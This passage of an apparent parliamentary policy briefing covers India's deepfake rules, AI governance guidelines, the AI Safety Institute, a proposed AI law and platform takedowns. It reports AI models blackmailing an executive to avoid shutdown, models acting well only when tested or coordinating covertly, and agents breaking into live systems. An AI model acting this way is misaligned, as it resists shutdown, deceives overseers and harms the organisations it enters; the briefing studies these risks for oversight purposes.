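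The government also points to its safeguards. A takedown notice must give reasons and come from a senior officer authorised in writing by the government. But the rules did not require anyone to tell the person whose post was removed. In early December 2026, MeitY advised platforms to pass takedown notices on to affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This should make it easier to contest a removal afterwards, but the advice does not cover orders under section 69A of the IT Act, the government's separate blocking power.

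Courts have ruled both for and against the government on related rules. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier amendment to the IT Rules that would have let a government unit label posts about government business as false. The government had argued that the unit would deal only with facts and that platforms could keep a flagged post up with a disclaimer. A year later the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, the government portal through which officials send takedown notices. X argued that the portal let officials censor posts without the protections in section 69A. The government replied that safe harbour is a privilege with conditions, and that a foreign company cannot claim the free-speech right that India's constitution gives to citizens. The court agreed with the government, and X appealed.

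Both rulings came before the SGI amendments. While the Karnataka judgment stands, it makes it harder for a platform to challenge the three-hour limit. An Indian user whose satire had been removed would be a stronger petitioner, because the citizenship argument would not apply.

On 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed tightening the rule so that the label stays visible for the whole length of a video. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) explains that a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The proposed wording, which Deccan Chronicle's *Govt proposes stricter AI norms* (2026) prints in full, would replace "prominent visibility" with "continuous and clearly visible display". This would help viewers who join a clip halfway through and make the label a little harder to crop out, but it would not affect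 videos that were never labelled.

A more important clause in the same package, first published on 30 March, would make obeying MeitY's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice part of due diligence, so a platform could lose its safe harbour by ignoring one. According to ThePrint, critics have argued that the government could then hold platforms liable for ignoring instructions that may have had no legislative or judicial scrutiny. The draft does limit these instructions, which must be in writing, state their legal basis and scope, and be consistent with the Act. In August, an official said the ministry might bring this clause into force separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

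The government issues advisories often. In November it sent streaming services and news sites an advisory on nine areas, ranging from time stamps on footage to AI-generated content, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). With the new clause in force, MeitY could set the next deadline for deepfakes by sending platforms a letter, without first publishing a draft or waiting for comments.

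## What would a review of AI safety examine?

The committee has taken up AI safety while the government is changing its position on it. Until the end of 2025, ministers maintained that existing laws and voluntary commitments were enough. Since June 2026 they have said that India needs a new law, but by early December MeitY had still not published the consultation paper meant to open the public debate.

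The review could influence the law before a bill exists. It will probably be most useful if it focuses on AI models that act against their developers' intentions, a risk that Indian policy acknowledges but no binding rule specifically addresses. It should also find out how much testing the IndiaAI Safety Institute actually does.

### Three problems that share a name

The committee's wording on AI safety is broad enough to cover three different problems, and a measure that solves one may do nothing about the others.

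An AI product can harm its users, or people it makes decisions about, without anyone intending it. A chatbot might give a diabetic the wrong dose, or a bank's model might turn down creditworthy applicants from one district. India deals with this mainly through general consumer and data protection laws, and through sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), but these leave gaps. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) noted that the data protection law does not regulate AI systems directly, which leaves questions about bias and accountability open.

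People can also deliberately use AI to hurt others, by faking a video, committing fraud or attacking a computer network. Indian policy covers this kind of misuse better than it covers other AI risks. The deepfake rules are binding, fraud is a crime whatever tool the offender uses, and CERT-In responds to cyberattacks.

Finally, a model may do something that neither its developer nor its user wants, and may hide it. In tests that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers had access to a fictional company's email, and many blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down, though nobody had asked them to. Neither consumer courts nor rules against deepfakes help with this problem.

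The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the non-binding national framework, mention all three problems. They sort AI risks into six groups: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and threats to national security. They also warn that advanced systems might communicate covertly or work together in ways that cause a "disruptive loss of control", a more direct statement of the danger than many governments had made by 2025.

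The remedies they offer for loss of control are more modest. A person should be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points. Systems that work too fast for that, such as those used in high-speed share trading, should have automatic circuit breakers. Critical sectors should also have regular monitoring, testing and audit trails. These measures suit a system that makes mistakes in a fixed job, but they are weaker against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the person checking it sees only its good behaviour.

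India's approach makes this gap harder to close. The Guidelines aim to govern the uses of AI through sector regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. The RBI, for example, oversees a bank's lending model, but a general-purpose model has no sector regulator until somebody puts it to a particular use. That leaves MeitY to oversee it, and the Guidelines also make MeitY responsible for promoting AI adoption.

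Loss of control was also missing from the concerns that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, listed on 8 October 2026. According to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026), he named cybersecurity, safety, harm to users, psychological disorders and deepfakes, and described the safety concern as related to the use of AI. Two weeks later, Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report whose title asks whether there will be a law to control AI, opened with worldwide concern about models that secretly break the limits their makers set. The committee could ask MeitY whether "AI safety" includes loss of control.

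### What the AI Governance Guidelines recommend

MeitY set up a committee in July 2025 to draft the Guidelines and released them that November. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) presented them as a milestone ahead of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in February 2026.

The drafting committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from an RBI committee's report on AI in finance. They are trust, putting people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, making systems "understandable by design", and a combined principle of safety, resilience and sustainability. Most governments would accept all of these except innovation over restraint, which favours responsible innovation over caution when all other things are equal. Other things are seldom equal, so officials can decide few cases on this principle alone, but it gives them a default preference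 for innovation.

The recommendations fall into six areas:

| Area | Main recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Wider access to data and computing power; tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI |
| Capacity building | Training for the public, officials, regulators and police |
| Policy and regulation | A review of existing laws, targeted amendments, and controlled trials of new technology |
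| Risk mitigation | An Indian system for classifying risks, a national database of AI incidents, and voluntary commitments |
| Accountability | Liability that varies with a company's role, the risk and the care it took; complaint procedures |
| Institutions | A coordinating group, an expert committee to advise it, and a properly funded Safety Institute |

The government set up the coordinating group in April 2026, with a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to support it, according to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column by a technology executive for the privacy association IAPP. The Guidelines had proposed calling it the AI Governance Group, but the government named it the AI Governance and Economic Group. The longer name may mean nothing, but the group's job was supposed to include studying emerging risks, and the parliamentary committee could ask how much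 time it spends on them.

Graded liability is the recommendation most likely to matter in court. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that misses a child's tumour. If the developer had tested the tool, published its error rates and warned against using it on children, the hospital would bear most of the responsibility. If the developer had hidden poor test results, it would bear more. The Guidelines also cite the RBI committee's view that regulators should be tolerant of a first or one-off failure. That is reasonable for fines, since AI systems make some errors even when people are careful. It would be much harder to defend if it also reduced the compensation an injured patient could recover, and the Guidelines don't say whether it would.

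The incident database involves a similar compromise. Organisations would report harm caused by AI without facing penalties for doing so, and the government would use the reports to identify common risks in India. Aviation safety has long relied on such confidential reporting. But airlines must report serious accidents, whereas the Guidelines only encourage reports about AI, so the companies with the most to hide could choose not to report. The Guidelines' action plan puts preparation for the database in the short term and its operation in the medium term. A year on, the committee can reasonably ask how many incidents the database holds or, if it hasn't opened, when it will.

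Almost everything else that the Guidelines ask of companies is voluntary. A company can adopt a code of practice, follow a technical standard or certify itself, but it faces no consequences if it doesn't. To encourage compliance, the Guidelines suggest official certificates, technical help, investment for responsible firms, and access to regulatory sandboxes. These are controlled trials in which a company gets some legal immunity if it publishes what it tested, what guardrails it used and what risks it saw.

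Official descriptions of the Guidelines differ somewhat on how strong they are. In December 2025, Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Two months later, the Bureau's summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), acknowledged that voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable. Since a document without legal force cannot stop a company from deploying a system, the December statement makes sense only if it means that sector regulators could step in under existing laws.

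The Guidelines rely on outside pressure to make companies keep their promises, including hearings at which parliamentary bodies question firms about their voluntary efforts. The committee's review would be such a hearing. The Guidelines also suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule with a period of 9 to 12 months, which ended in November 2026. The committee could start by asking for the schedule and the names of companies that have made commitments.

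### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small centre within the IndiaAI Mission coordinates separate projects run by universities, research bodies and companies. This is a cheap way to use expertise that India already has, especially in its many languages. Britain instead hired a central team of researchers who test models themselves. A central team can build up experience from one model to the next, and a company is more likely to share an unreleased model with one team than with a dozen universities.

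The institute has a broad role on paper. JSA (2025), a law firm, lists research, risk assessment, safety testing and draft standards among its functions, and the Guidelines add writing notes to explain how existing laws apply to AI. The press office's February 2026 summary lists the institute among the new bodies that the Guidelines recommend establishing, while MeitY's most senior official, S. Krishnan, wrote in the foreword that the Mission had already set it up. This may just be loose drafting, but a review could usefully ask how many people work at the hub and whether the institute has any power to demand information.

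The 13 responsible-AI projects account for most of the institute's visible work. MeitY chose eight of them in October 2024, before the institute existed, on topics such as removing bias from training data and removing learnt information from models. The later five include the deepfake detectors and Anvil, a tool that attacks language models to find their weaknesses. Most of the projects therefore deal with harm to users or with misuse. Anvil comes closest to testing what models do, but testing whether an outsider can trick a model is different from testing whether the model is deceiving its developer.

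There is little sign that the institute has tested the world's leading models. In late July 2026 the government gave Parliament a progress report on the IndiaAI Mission. According to Nadkarni's summary, the report gives figures for projects, fellowships, laboratories and hours of processor time, but includes no test results. Britain's institute published evaluations of named American models in late 2024, including some it carried out before the models were released. The Indian institute may have done tests that it hasn't published. If so, the committee can ask for the results in private.

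Money is an obvious constraint. The Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar was allotted Rs 20.46 crore over five years (roughly $2.5 million at the exchange rate of the time), about 0.2 per cent of the total. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute £100 million in 2023, about fifty times as much.

The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers cost less in India and the institute can presumably use processors that the Mission pays for under another heading. But the pillar's budget also has to cover checklists, guidelines and all the projects, which probably leaves little for a permanent testing team.

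The allocation may change. In June 2026 officials were discussing a larger budget and a new structure for the Mission, according to TelecomLive's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*. Safety would be one of four pillars, alongside sovereignty, talent and research, instead of one of seven, but that won't help unless its allocation changes too.

MeitY could also require some testing without a new law or much new money. The government has selected proposals for 20 Indian models, 12 large and eight small. For the first start-ups it chose, it planned to cover up to a quarter of their computing costs, with 60 per cent of that support in exchange for shares. A funder and part-owner can insist on a safety test before release. The government could also require tests of the AI it buys. Vaishnaw said in October that firms would have to join an approved panel before bidding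 to supply AI to departments, and passing the institute's tests could be a condition of joining. Ministries have already sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI. None of this would apply to a foreign company that only sells subscriptions to the public, but the institute would get practice on models whose makers have a reason to cooperate.

### How the government came round to a law

India's first attempt to control the release of AI models lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's permission before offering untested or unreliable models to Indian users. It withdrew that requirement on 15 March after an outcry from start-ups and investors. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that such advisories are not binding under Indian law, though they show how the government is thinking.

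For the next two years the government preferred to avoid a general AI law but never ruled one out. In September 2025, when Vaishnaw was promising the Guidelines, the plan was that the parts needed for citizens' safety could become law over time while the rest stayed a framework, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025). A month later he said that AI could not be regulated "simply by passing a law" and that a technical solution was also needed, NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025) reported.

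The Guidelines that November also concluded that a separate law was not needed "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks, and put new laws in the long-term part of their action plan. On 19 December 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha again that it could rely on existing laws and sector regulators and did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage.

By June 2026 Vaishnaw saw "a requirement for a new law" because the world of AI was very different from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000. On 3 July Krishnan said that existing law had been adequate so far but that the time had probably come for separate legislation. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) also quotes him as saying that officials can prepare a draft but that he could not say when a law would come out. On 9 July he announced that the ministry would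 start drafting and consult interested groups.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw said he would ask MeitY for a consultation paper on regulation, focused on safety, within a month. On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi, he went further and said that AI's risks now called for a law. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported that the paper would appear in the "coming weeks", a looser timeline than his original one-month deadline. He gave no draft obligations, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), but said that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. He also urged the countries with the most advanced AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology.

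These remarks gave a new reason for a change in position that the government had already made in the summer. In June the reason was that the old IT Act fitted AI badly, and by October it was the level of risk. EconoTimes treated the remarks as the change itself and noted that he had not explained it. The two reasons suggest different laws. India needs clearer definitions and liability rules if the problem is the IT Act, but tests before release and someone with the power to act on them if the problem is what new models can do.

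The paper did not appear in November, and by 6 December it was about four weeks late. That day, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and placed the delay in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption.

A delay of that length is ordinary for Indian AI policy. Vaishnaw had hoped to release the Guidelines by 28 September 2025, but they came out more than five weeks later. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first working paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. It had not prepared the second by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The missed deadline is therefore weak evidence that the government has lost interest in a law.

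MeitY's reason for the delay is reasonable, because a paper that dealt mainly with deepfakes and harm to users would have missed the risks from the most capable models. But MeitY could always give this reason, because companies will keep releasing more advanced models, including in January and again in the spring. The committee could help by asking for a publication date and suggesting that MeitY update the paper later if needed.

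It could also ask how long the public will have to reply. When MeitY released an earlier draft of the Guidelines in January 2025, it first allowed 20 days for comments and later extended the deadline. The Internet Freedom Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, called the original period far too short for meaningful participation.

### A new law, amendments or voluntary rules?

Vaishnaw and Krishnan now favour a dedicated law, and the committee asked the government in March 2026 to explore one. The best argument for such a law is that existing statutes attach duties to the wrong actors. The Guidelines accept that the IT Act's category of intermediary fits generative AI badly, and no Indian statute clearly sets out what the developer of a general-purpose model must test, or whom it must notify when something goes wrong. Nadkarni adds a more practical argument, that a central law could help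 organise the growing number of principles, government bodies, sector requirements and court decisions.

The usual reply is that AI changes faster than Parliament can legislate, so an AI law could end up regulating models that nobody used any more. The history of India's data protection law supports this. Parliament passed it in August 2023, six years after the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. When the Guidelines appeared more than two years later, the government had still not issued the rules needed to bring the law into force.

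Parliament could avoid that by passing a short law and letting MeitY fill in the details through rules, as it does under the IT Act. The rules would be quicker to update, but the ministry would gain wide power over a technology that people use to speak, search and organise. The argument about a dedicated law is therefore partly about how much to trust MeitY. Supporters of a short law would need to write in limits, such as a duty to publish drafts, a right of appeal and a narrow definition of the models it covers.

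The Guidelines favour amending existing laws, and the government agreed with this approach until at least December 2025. It is good at finding specific problems that a general AI law could easily miss. For example, India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, to prevent sex-selective abortion. The Guidelines point out that an AI model for reading medical scans could be misused to reveal the sex, and propose reviewing the ban.

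Courts can also apply existing laws more broadly than policymakers expect. The Guidelines doubted that India's copyright exceptions covered much of modern AI training and suggested an amendment. But on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court found in a preliminary ruling that the exceptions did cover OpenAI's storage of news reports for training, and refused the news agency ANI an interim order. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes about a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family, without needing a deepfake-specific law.

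The Gadkari case also shows the limits of relying on old law. Most people who appear in a deepfake cannot afford the High Court hearing that a cabinet minister can get, and the judges asked why platforms made victims go to court over clearly abusive material. Amendments are also a weaker tool for dealing with loss of control, because India has no existing rules to amend on testing general-purpose models.

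The Guidelines favour voluntary rules for now because such rules can change quickly, do not burden young companies, and produce evidence that regulators can later use to write binding ones. Vaishnaw, even while promising regulation, said in October that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility". Developers know their models better than any ministry, and because nobody yet has a reliable test for deception, a detailed legal standard might lock in a bad test.

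Voluntary rules work worst on the companies that most need them. A developer that is behind its competitors has a strong reason to skip a safety test, and its customers have no way of knowing if it does. The Guidelines partly acknowledge this, stating that some voluntary measures are expected to become mandatory as the industry matures, but they do not specify what would trigger the change. The committee could press for a specific trigger, such as a serious incident, a level of capability, or a date.

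The government often describes its position as "techno-legal", meaning that software should enforce what the law requires. One Indian data-sharing system, for example, releases a person's records only when it receives a digital token proving consent. This approach works when software can check whether a rule has been followed. Software cannot yet verify that a model is honest, so the approach is most useful for privacy and labelling and least useful for loss of control.

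India can use different approaches for different risks. Existing law, with amendments, can probably deal with most harm to users and most misuse, where courts and regulators already know what to look for. The case for a new statute is strongest for the most capable models. The statute could require developers to test these models before releasing them in India, report serious incidents, and give the Safety Institute enough access to check the test results. The institute would need staff who can do this, and its present share of the Mission's budget would not pay for many of them.

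## What has the committee asked of social media companies?

On 3 August 2026 the committee questioned Meta, Google, X and Snapchat, mainly about online fraud, a Facebook post by the Prime Minister that Meta had taken down, and advertisements that allegedly led Instagram users to child sexual abuse material. Meta offered to apologise for removing the post. The committee gave the companies ten days to answer the remaining questions in writing.

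The 2026-27 committee inherits this evidence and an unresolved conflict. Child protection groups and the Supreme Court want platforms to do more against illegal material, while journalists and digital rights groups object that police already get too much content removed with too little oversight. Judging by press accounts, the August hearing dealt mostly with the complaint that platforms do too little, and members worried about censorship mainly when they thought a company was responsible for it.

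### How the hearing came about

A large student protest ended on 25 July, nine days before the hearing, after the education minister resigned. A movement calling itself the Cockroach Janta Party had led 36 days of demonstrations over irregularities in NEET-UG, the national entrance exam for medical colleges. It relied heavily on Instagram to mobilise supporters, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta, X, Google and Snapchat summoned by Parliament panel* (2026). On 27 July, Delhi Police told platforms to remove posts from the protests that abused the Prime Minister, according to webindia123's *Parliamentary panel calls Google, Meta, X, Snapchat for discussion on Digital platforms*.

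News of the summons came out on 28 July. Rediff's *Parliament to grill Instagram, other social media platforms on user privacy* (2026) said the hearing would focus on privacy, public order and the platforms' role in the protests. But the same day, Meta admitted it had wrongly removed a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and this became a large part of the hearing.

All the companies called seem to have attended. Deccan Chronicle's *Google, Meta Representatives Appear Before Parliamentary IT Panel* (2026) lists Snapchat, Google, X and Meta, along with Home Secretary Govind Mohan and MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan. According to ANI's *Panel Grills Meta Over PM's Post Removal, Cyber Fraud, AI Misuse* (2026), executives from Meta, X and YouTube, which Google owns, answered questions. None of the published accounts mentions an answer from Snapchat.

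These accounts give most of their space to what the chair, Nishikant Dubey, asked. Opposition members may have pressed other points that nobody leaked.

### The Prime Minister's post

In a video posted on 23 July, Modi promised students strict action against exam leaks. Several days later, Facebook users in India lost access to the video for more than four hours. Meta blamed a technical error, restored the video and apologised.

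That explanation did not fully explain the notice users saw. Singh (2026), in *Meta ready to apologise for brief restriction of PM Modi’s Facebook post*, reported that it said the video was unavailable in their region because of a legal request. Platforms normally show such a notice after a government or court demand. Either Meta's system displayed the wrong notice, or someone's legal request had covered the Prime Minister's post.

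According to Free Press Journal's *'Cannot Be Dismissed As A Technical Error'*, the committee asked for the post's full audit trail, from the first report against it to its restoration, and asked whether the removal was a system failure or deliberate. MeitY had already found Meta's explanation inadequate.

Meta's representatives told the committee that they regretted the incident and were ready to apologise. According to The New Indian Express' *Meta grilled by parliamentary panel over PM Modi post glitch, algorithmic bias* (2026), a BJP member replied that "accountability must be fixed" and demanded legal action. After the meeting, Dubey asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to apologise in person and warned that the government could remove the company's safe harbour.

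Safe harbour covers content that a company leaves up, so removing it would be an odd penalty for Meta's mistake, which was to take something down. A minister also cannot cancel the protection, because the courts decide when it applies. ThePrint's *Sahyog portal* (2026) reports a parliamentary panel's finding that no platform had ever lost safe harbour, even after delays in obeying takedown notices.

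The committee also said that ordinary users can hardly feel protected if this can happen to the Prime Minister. But Meta told the government that it had added several levels of senior review for posts by Modi and other important accounts, which wouldn't help a student whose protest video disappears. Dubey's request that platforms publicly explain action against accounts would help her more, if it covered every account.

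Members also suspected bias. They asked whether Facebook promotes some parties' content more than others', and why several "pro-India" pages had disappeared without explanation. Dubey raised the idea of an outside audit of how platforms use AI to moderate content. Such an audit could test both these claims and complaints from government critics.

### Fraud missing from the monthly reports

The committee told the companies that Indians lost about Rs 22,495 crore to cybercrime in 2025, in about 28.15 lakh (2.815 million) reported cases. The figures come from the Ministry of Home Affairs, and ThePrint reports them alongside those for 2024.

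| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported cases | 22.68 lakh | 28.15 lakh |
| Reported losses | Rs 22,845 crore | Rs 22,495 crore |
| First information reports, which open a police investigation | 66,370 | 55,484 |

Cases rose by 24 per cent while losses fell slightly. About one case in 50 led to a police investigation in 2025. Ministry sources told ThePrint that banks and police had blocked money before complaints reached that stage, which may explain part of the fall from 2024.

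The reported loss is more certain than the number of cases. *Over 24 Lakh Cyber Complaints, ₹22,495 Crore Fraud Reported In 2025* (Sharma, 2026) gives the same loss but a little over 24 lakh complaints, all made through the national reporting portal. The other, higher count may include complaints made by other routes. Outlook Money puts reported losses from 2021 to May 2026 at Rs 64,447 crore, so 2024 and 2025 account for about 70 per cent of them.

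Investment scams took roughly Rs 17,000 crore in 2025, more than 75 per cent of the money lost to fraud. In a typical case, a victim joins a chat group full of apparently successful investors, installs a fake trading app and watches invented profits grow until they try to withdraw the money. CyberPeace, an Indian online safety organisation, says these scams account for 76 per cent of losses but only 35 per cent of complaints. The average investment victim therefore lost about six times as much as the average victim of other frauds. Victims get back only about 2.18 per cent of the losses they report.

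The national totals do not show how much of the fraud passed through the companies that attended, because they also include scams by telephone, text message and email. The committee had better evidence from Hyderabad, reported in most detail in *Panel turns heat on big tech* (Singh, 2026). Police there linked 2,367 cybercrime cases to Meta's services between 2024 and mid-2026. Almost 90 per cent involved WhatsApp, and nearly two-thirds concerned fake investments.

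The IT Rules make large platforms report each month on the complaints they received and what they did about them, but don't prescribe categories. One platform put 92 per cent of its complaints under "Other", so readers couldn't tell what those complaints were about. Another banned more than 72 lakh Indian accounts in a month without explaining why. Singh doesn't name either company. Dubey asked why fraud had no category of its own, and why platforms don't publish how much of it they detect.

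A common form for these reports would be inexpensive, and it is probably the best idea to come out of the hearing. It could cover fraud, impersonation, child abuse and government notices separately, giving the number of complaints, the action taken and the time it took for each. The committee could then compare companies, although a company that makes complaining difficult could still look better than it should because it would report fewer complaints.

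Dubey also asked whether complaints to the national portal should go straight to platforms, how fast platforms could remove scam advertisements, and how they stop banned advertisers from returning. He asked whether a trading app that fails checks with SEBI, the securities regulator, should lose the right to advertise. Such a ban is easy to justify, since a platform can check an advertiser before taking its money. It would do less to stop scams on WhatsApp, where encryption prevents Meta from reading messages and the company has to rely on users' reports and suspicious patterns, such as a new account that adds hundreds of strangers to groups.

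### Advertisements and child abuse material

BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations unit, reported that Instagram had run paid advertisements leading users to channels that offered child sexual abuse material. The government sent Meta a notice about the advertisements in early July. The committee asked how they had passed review, how many Meta had found in India and worldwide, and whether Meta had disciplined anyone. It also asked whether the Home Ministry or its cybercrime centre had noticed the advertisements before the BBC did. No account gives Meta's answers.

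The committee cited section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act, under which a platform loses immunity if it fails to act after gaining actual knowledge, or receiving a government notice, that its systems are being used for an unlawful act. Singh's paraphrase was broader because it left out the requirement of knowledge or notice. Meta could answer that it did not know about the unlawful use.

The committee has a better argument when it comes to advertisements. Section 79 also requires an intermediary not to select who receives a transmission. A company that reviews an advertisement, takes payment for it and decides which users see it looks much less like a neutral host than one that stores a user's photograph.

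Eleven days after the hearing, the Supreme Court took up the same allegations in *Just Rights For Children Alliance & Another Versus S. Harish & Others* (2026). The court had ruled in September 2024 that a platform keeps safe harbour only if it removes child abuse material and reports it immediately to the Indian police. The child protection groups that brought the case argued that platforms still send reports only to a centre in the United States, which passes them to Indian authorities. They asked for a uniform procedure, a central reporting portal and prosecution of companies that don't report.

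The court did not grant these requests in August, but it called the concerns serious and told the government to reply by 24 September. On 25 September, LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Daily Round-Up* (2026) listed a report that the court had faulted the government for not informing it of the steps taken.

### Age limits

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since December 2025, and Indian politicians soon took up the idea. Ministers in Goa and Andhra Pradesh said in January 2026 that they were studying similar limits, and Karnataka's chief minister announced a ban for under-16s in his budget speech that March. The central government's Economic Survey also suggested in January that age-based limits deserved consideration.

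A state would struggle to enforce a ban alone, because India's constitution gives Parliament, not the states, the power to legislate on communications. States have more control over schools, where they can restrict phones. A national limit would probably need an amendment to the IT Rules or a new law. In October the Supreme Court asked the central government to respond to an Indore school's plea for age-based restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks Centre’s response to plea for restrictions on children’s social media* (2026).

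India's 2023 data protection law is milder than a ban. It requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before processing the data of anyone under 18, so a 12-year-old can join a platform if a parent agrees. The government is bringing the law into force in stages.

Supporters of a ban say parents cannot keep a child off social media on their own when every classmate has an account. The main objection is that to exclude a 14-year-old, a platform has to check every user's age, with an identity document, a face scan or somebody else's confirmation. That creates new records of who is behind each account, which could expose a woman hiding from an abusive husband or an official reporting corruption. Many Indian children also use a parent's phone, so a check made once at sign-up would miss them.

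### Sahyog and the censorship dispute

Objections to government takedowns centre on the Sahyog portal, which the Home Ministry launched in October 2024. Vajiram & Ravi, a coaching institute for civil service exams, describes it as a channel between central agencies, state police and platforms. Companies have three hours to obey a notice sent through it.

Use of the portal grew quickly. Drishti IAS, another coaching institute, counts 130 notices by April 2025. The Wire (2026) reports more than 2,300 notices to 19 platforms by that October, citing figures the *Indian Express* obtained through a right-to-information request. If the two counts are comparable, more than nine-tenths of the notices came after April. The Wire also objects that the ministry's manuals for the portal make it easy to delete posts in bulk without much thought about each one.

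Meta's own figures are much larger. The company restricted more than 41,000 items in India between July and December 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, according to *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026), an article on the news site Newslaundry. One notice can list many posts, and Meta presumably also counts court orders and other legal demands, so this total doesn't measure Sahyog alone. It also doesn't separate fraudulent advertisements from political speech, so it can't show on its own that censorship has tripled.

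The article gives the example of Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist who received two notices from X about his posts. One post showed a Hindu nationalist activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. The other showed pilgrims blocking a highway, and police claimed the post promoted violence. Gupta said that police inspectors had sent both requests and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them. Under the IT Rules, only officers at least four ranks above inspector can issue takedown notices. If Gupta's account is right, either the police ignored the rule or they made informal requests and X passed them on.

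The legal dispute is about which power the government may use. Under section 69A of the IT Act, a committee of officials must examine a blocking request first. X says this is the only route. The government relies on section 79(3)(b), which covers any unlawful act and which many more officials can use.

The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge in September 2025, calling Sahyog "an instrument of public good". X and DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, have appealed against the ruling. In February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought separate challenges in the Bombay High Court. Kamra argues that the portal and the rule behind it allow takedowns on "wholly vague grounds", Scroll reported.

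On 22 July the Supreme Court paused all four cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them itself, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reported. The Supreme Court's order doesn't stop officials from using the portal in the meantime.

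Other courts have pressed X to join the portal. In February, Delhi High Court judges remarked during a hearing that safe harbour does not let a platform refuse to cooperate over crimes, according to India TV (2026). LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reported that in August X asked the court to modify a direction to join.

The Supreme Court may give Sahyog more to do. In October it said it hoped the portal could help detect and remove child abuse material, and that it expected much more from Sahyog than the portal could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). So judges could come to rely on the portal before deciding whether it is lawful.

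The committee had a chance to ask about all this in August. SFLC.in, a digital rights organisation in New Delhi, sent it questions to put to the companies. As SFLC.in (2026) summarises them, they covered:

- how platforms explain takedowns and how they handled posts about protests;
- automated moderation, community standards, copyright claims and "shadow banning", which means showing a user's posts to fewer people without saying so;
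- the privacy and safety of women and children;
- the platforms' role in the use of facial recognition at the recent protests.

Members asked about automated moderation, reduced visibility and child safety. No press account mentions a question about facial recognition or about the notices Delhi Police had sent a week earlier. Either question would have been awkward for Mohan, who attended the meeting and whose ministry controls Delhi Police and runs Sahyog.

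### One deadline for very different posts

The three-hour limit shows the conflict most clearly. If a police officer sends a platform two notices at 9:00, one about a channel selling child abuse material and the other about Gupta's video of the blocked highway, the platform has until noon to act on both.

Three hours is, if anything, too long to leave the channel up. Its material is illegal whoever posts it, a trained moderator can recognise it in seconds, and nobody loses anything of value when it is removed. The video is harder to judge, because whether it promotes violence or reports on a public disturbance depends on the caption, the speaker and events that a moderator may know nothing about. The company risks more by keeping the video than by removing it, so it will probably remove it.

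Supporters of fast removal reply that a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. Critics answer that a news video restored a week later has lost most of its audience, and that freelancers like Gupta have no other outlet. These critics want disputed speech handled under section 69A, which has a committee and a written procedure.

The government has a good answer to part of this. The grounds in section 69A concern the security of the state and public order, not ordinary investment scams, so officials need another way to get scams removed quickly. That is a reason to have a fast channel for fraud, child abuse and intimate images, but not to send complaints about news footage through it. If most Sahyog notices concern cybercrime, handling complaints about news footage separately would make little difference to the police. The Home Ministry could show whether most do by publishing the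 number of notices for each offence.

Officials can also limit the damage by acting against individual posts instead of whole accounts. For example, the Delhi High Court (2026) told a government committee to identify the posts it objected to on a blocked X account. X would then withhold those posts and restore the rest.

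## What will the cybersecurity review have to deal with?

On 15 October 2026, the day after the committee met to settle its subjects, CERT-In announced that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. An AI agent is software that can plan and carry out a long series of actions on a computer by itself. Some of the agents belonged to AI companies that were testing them. In other incidents, criminals had used agents to break in for money.

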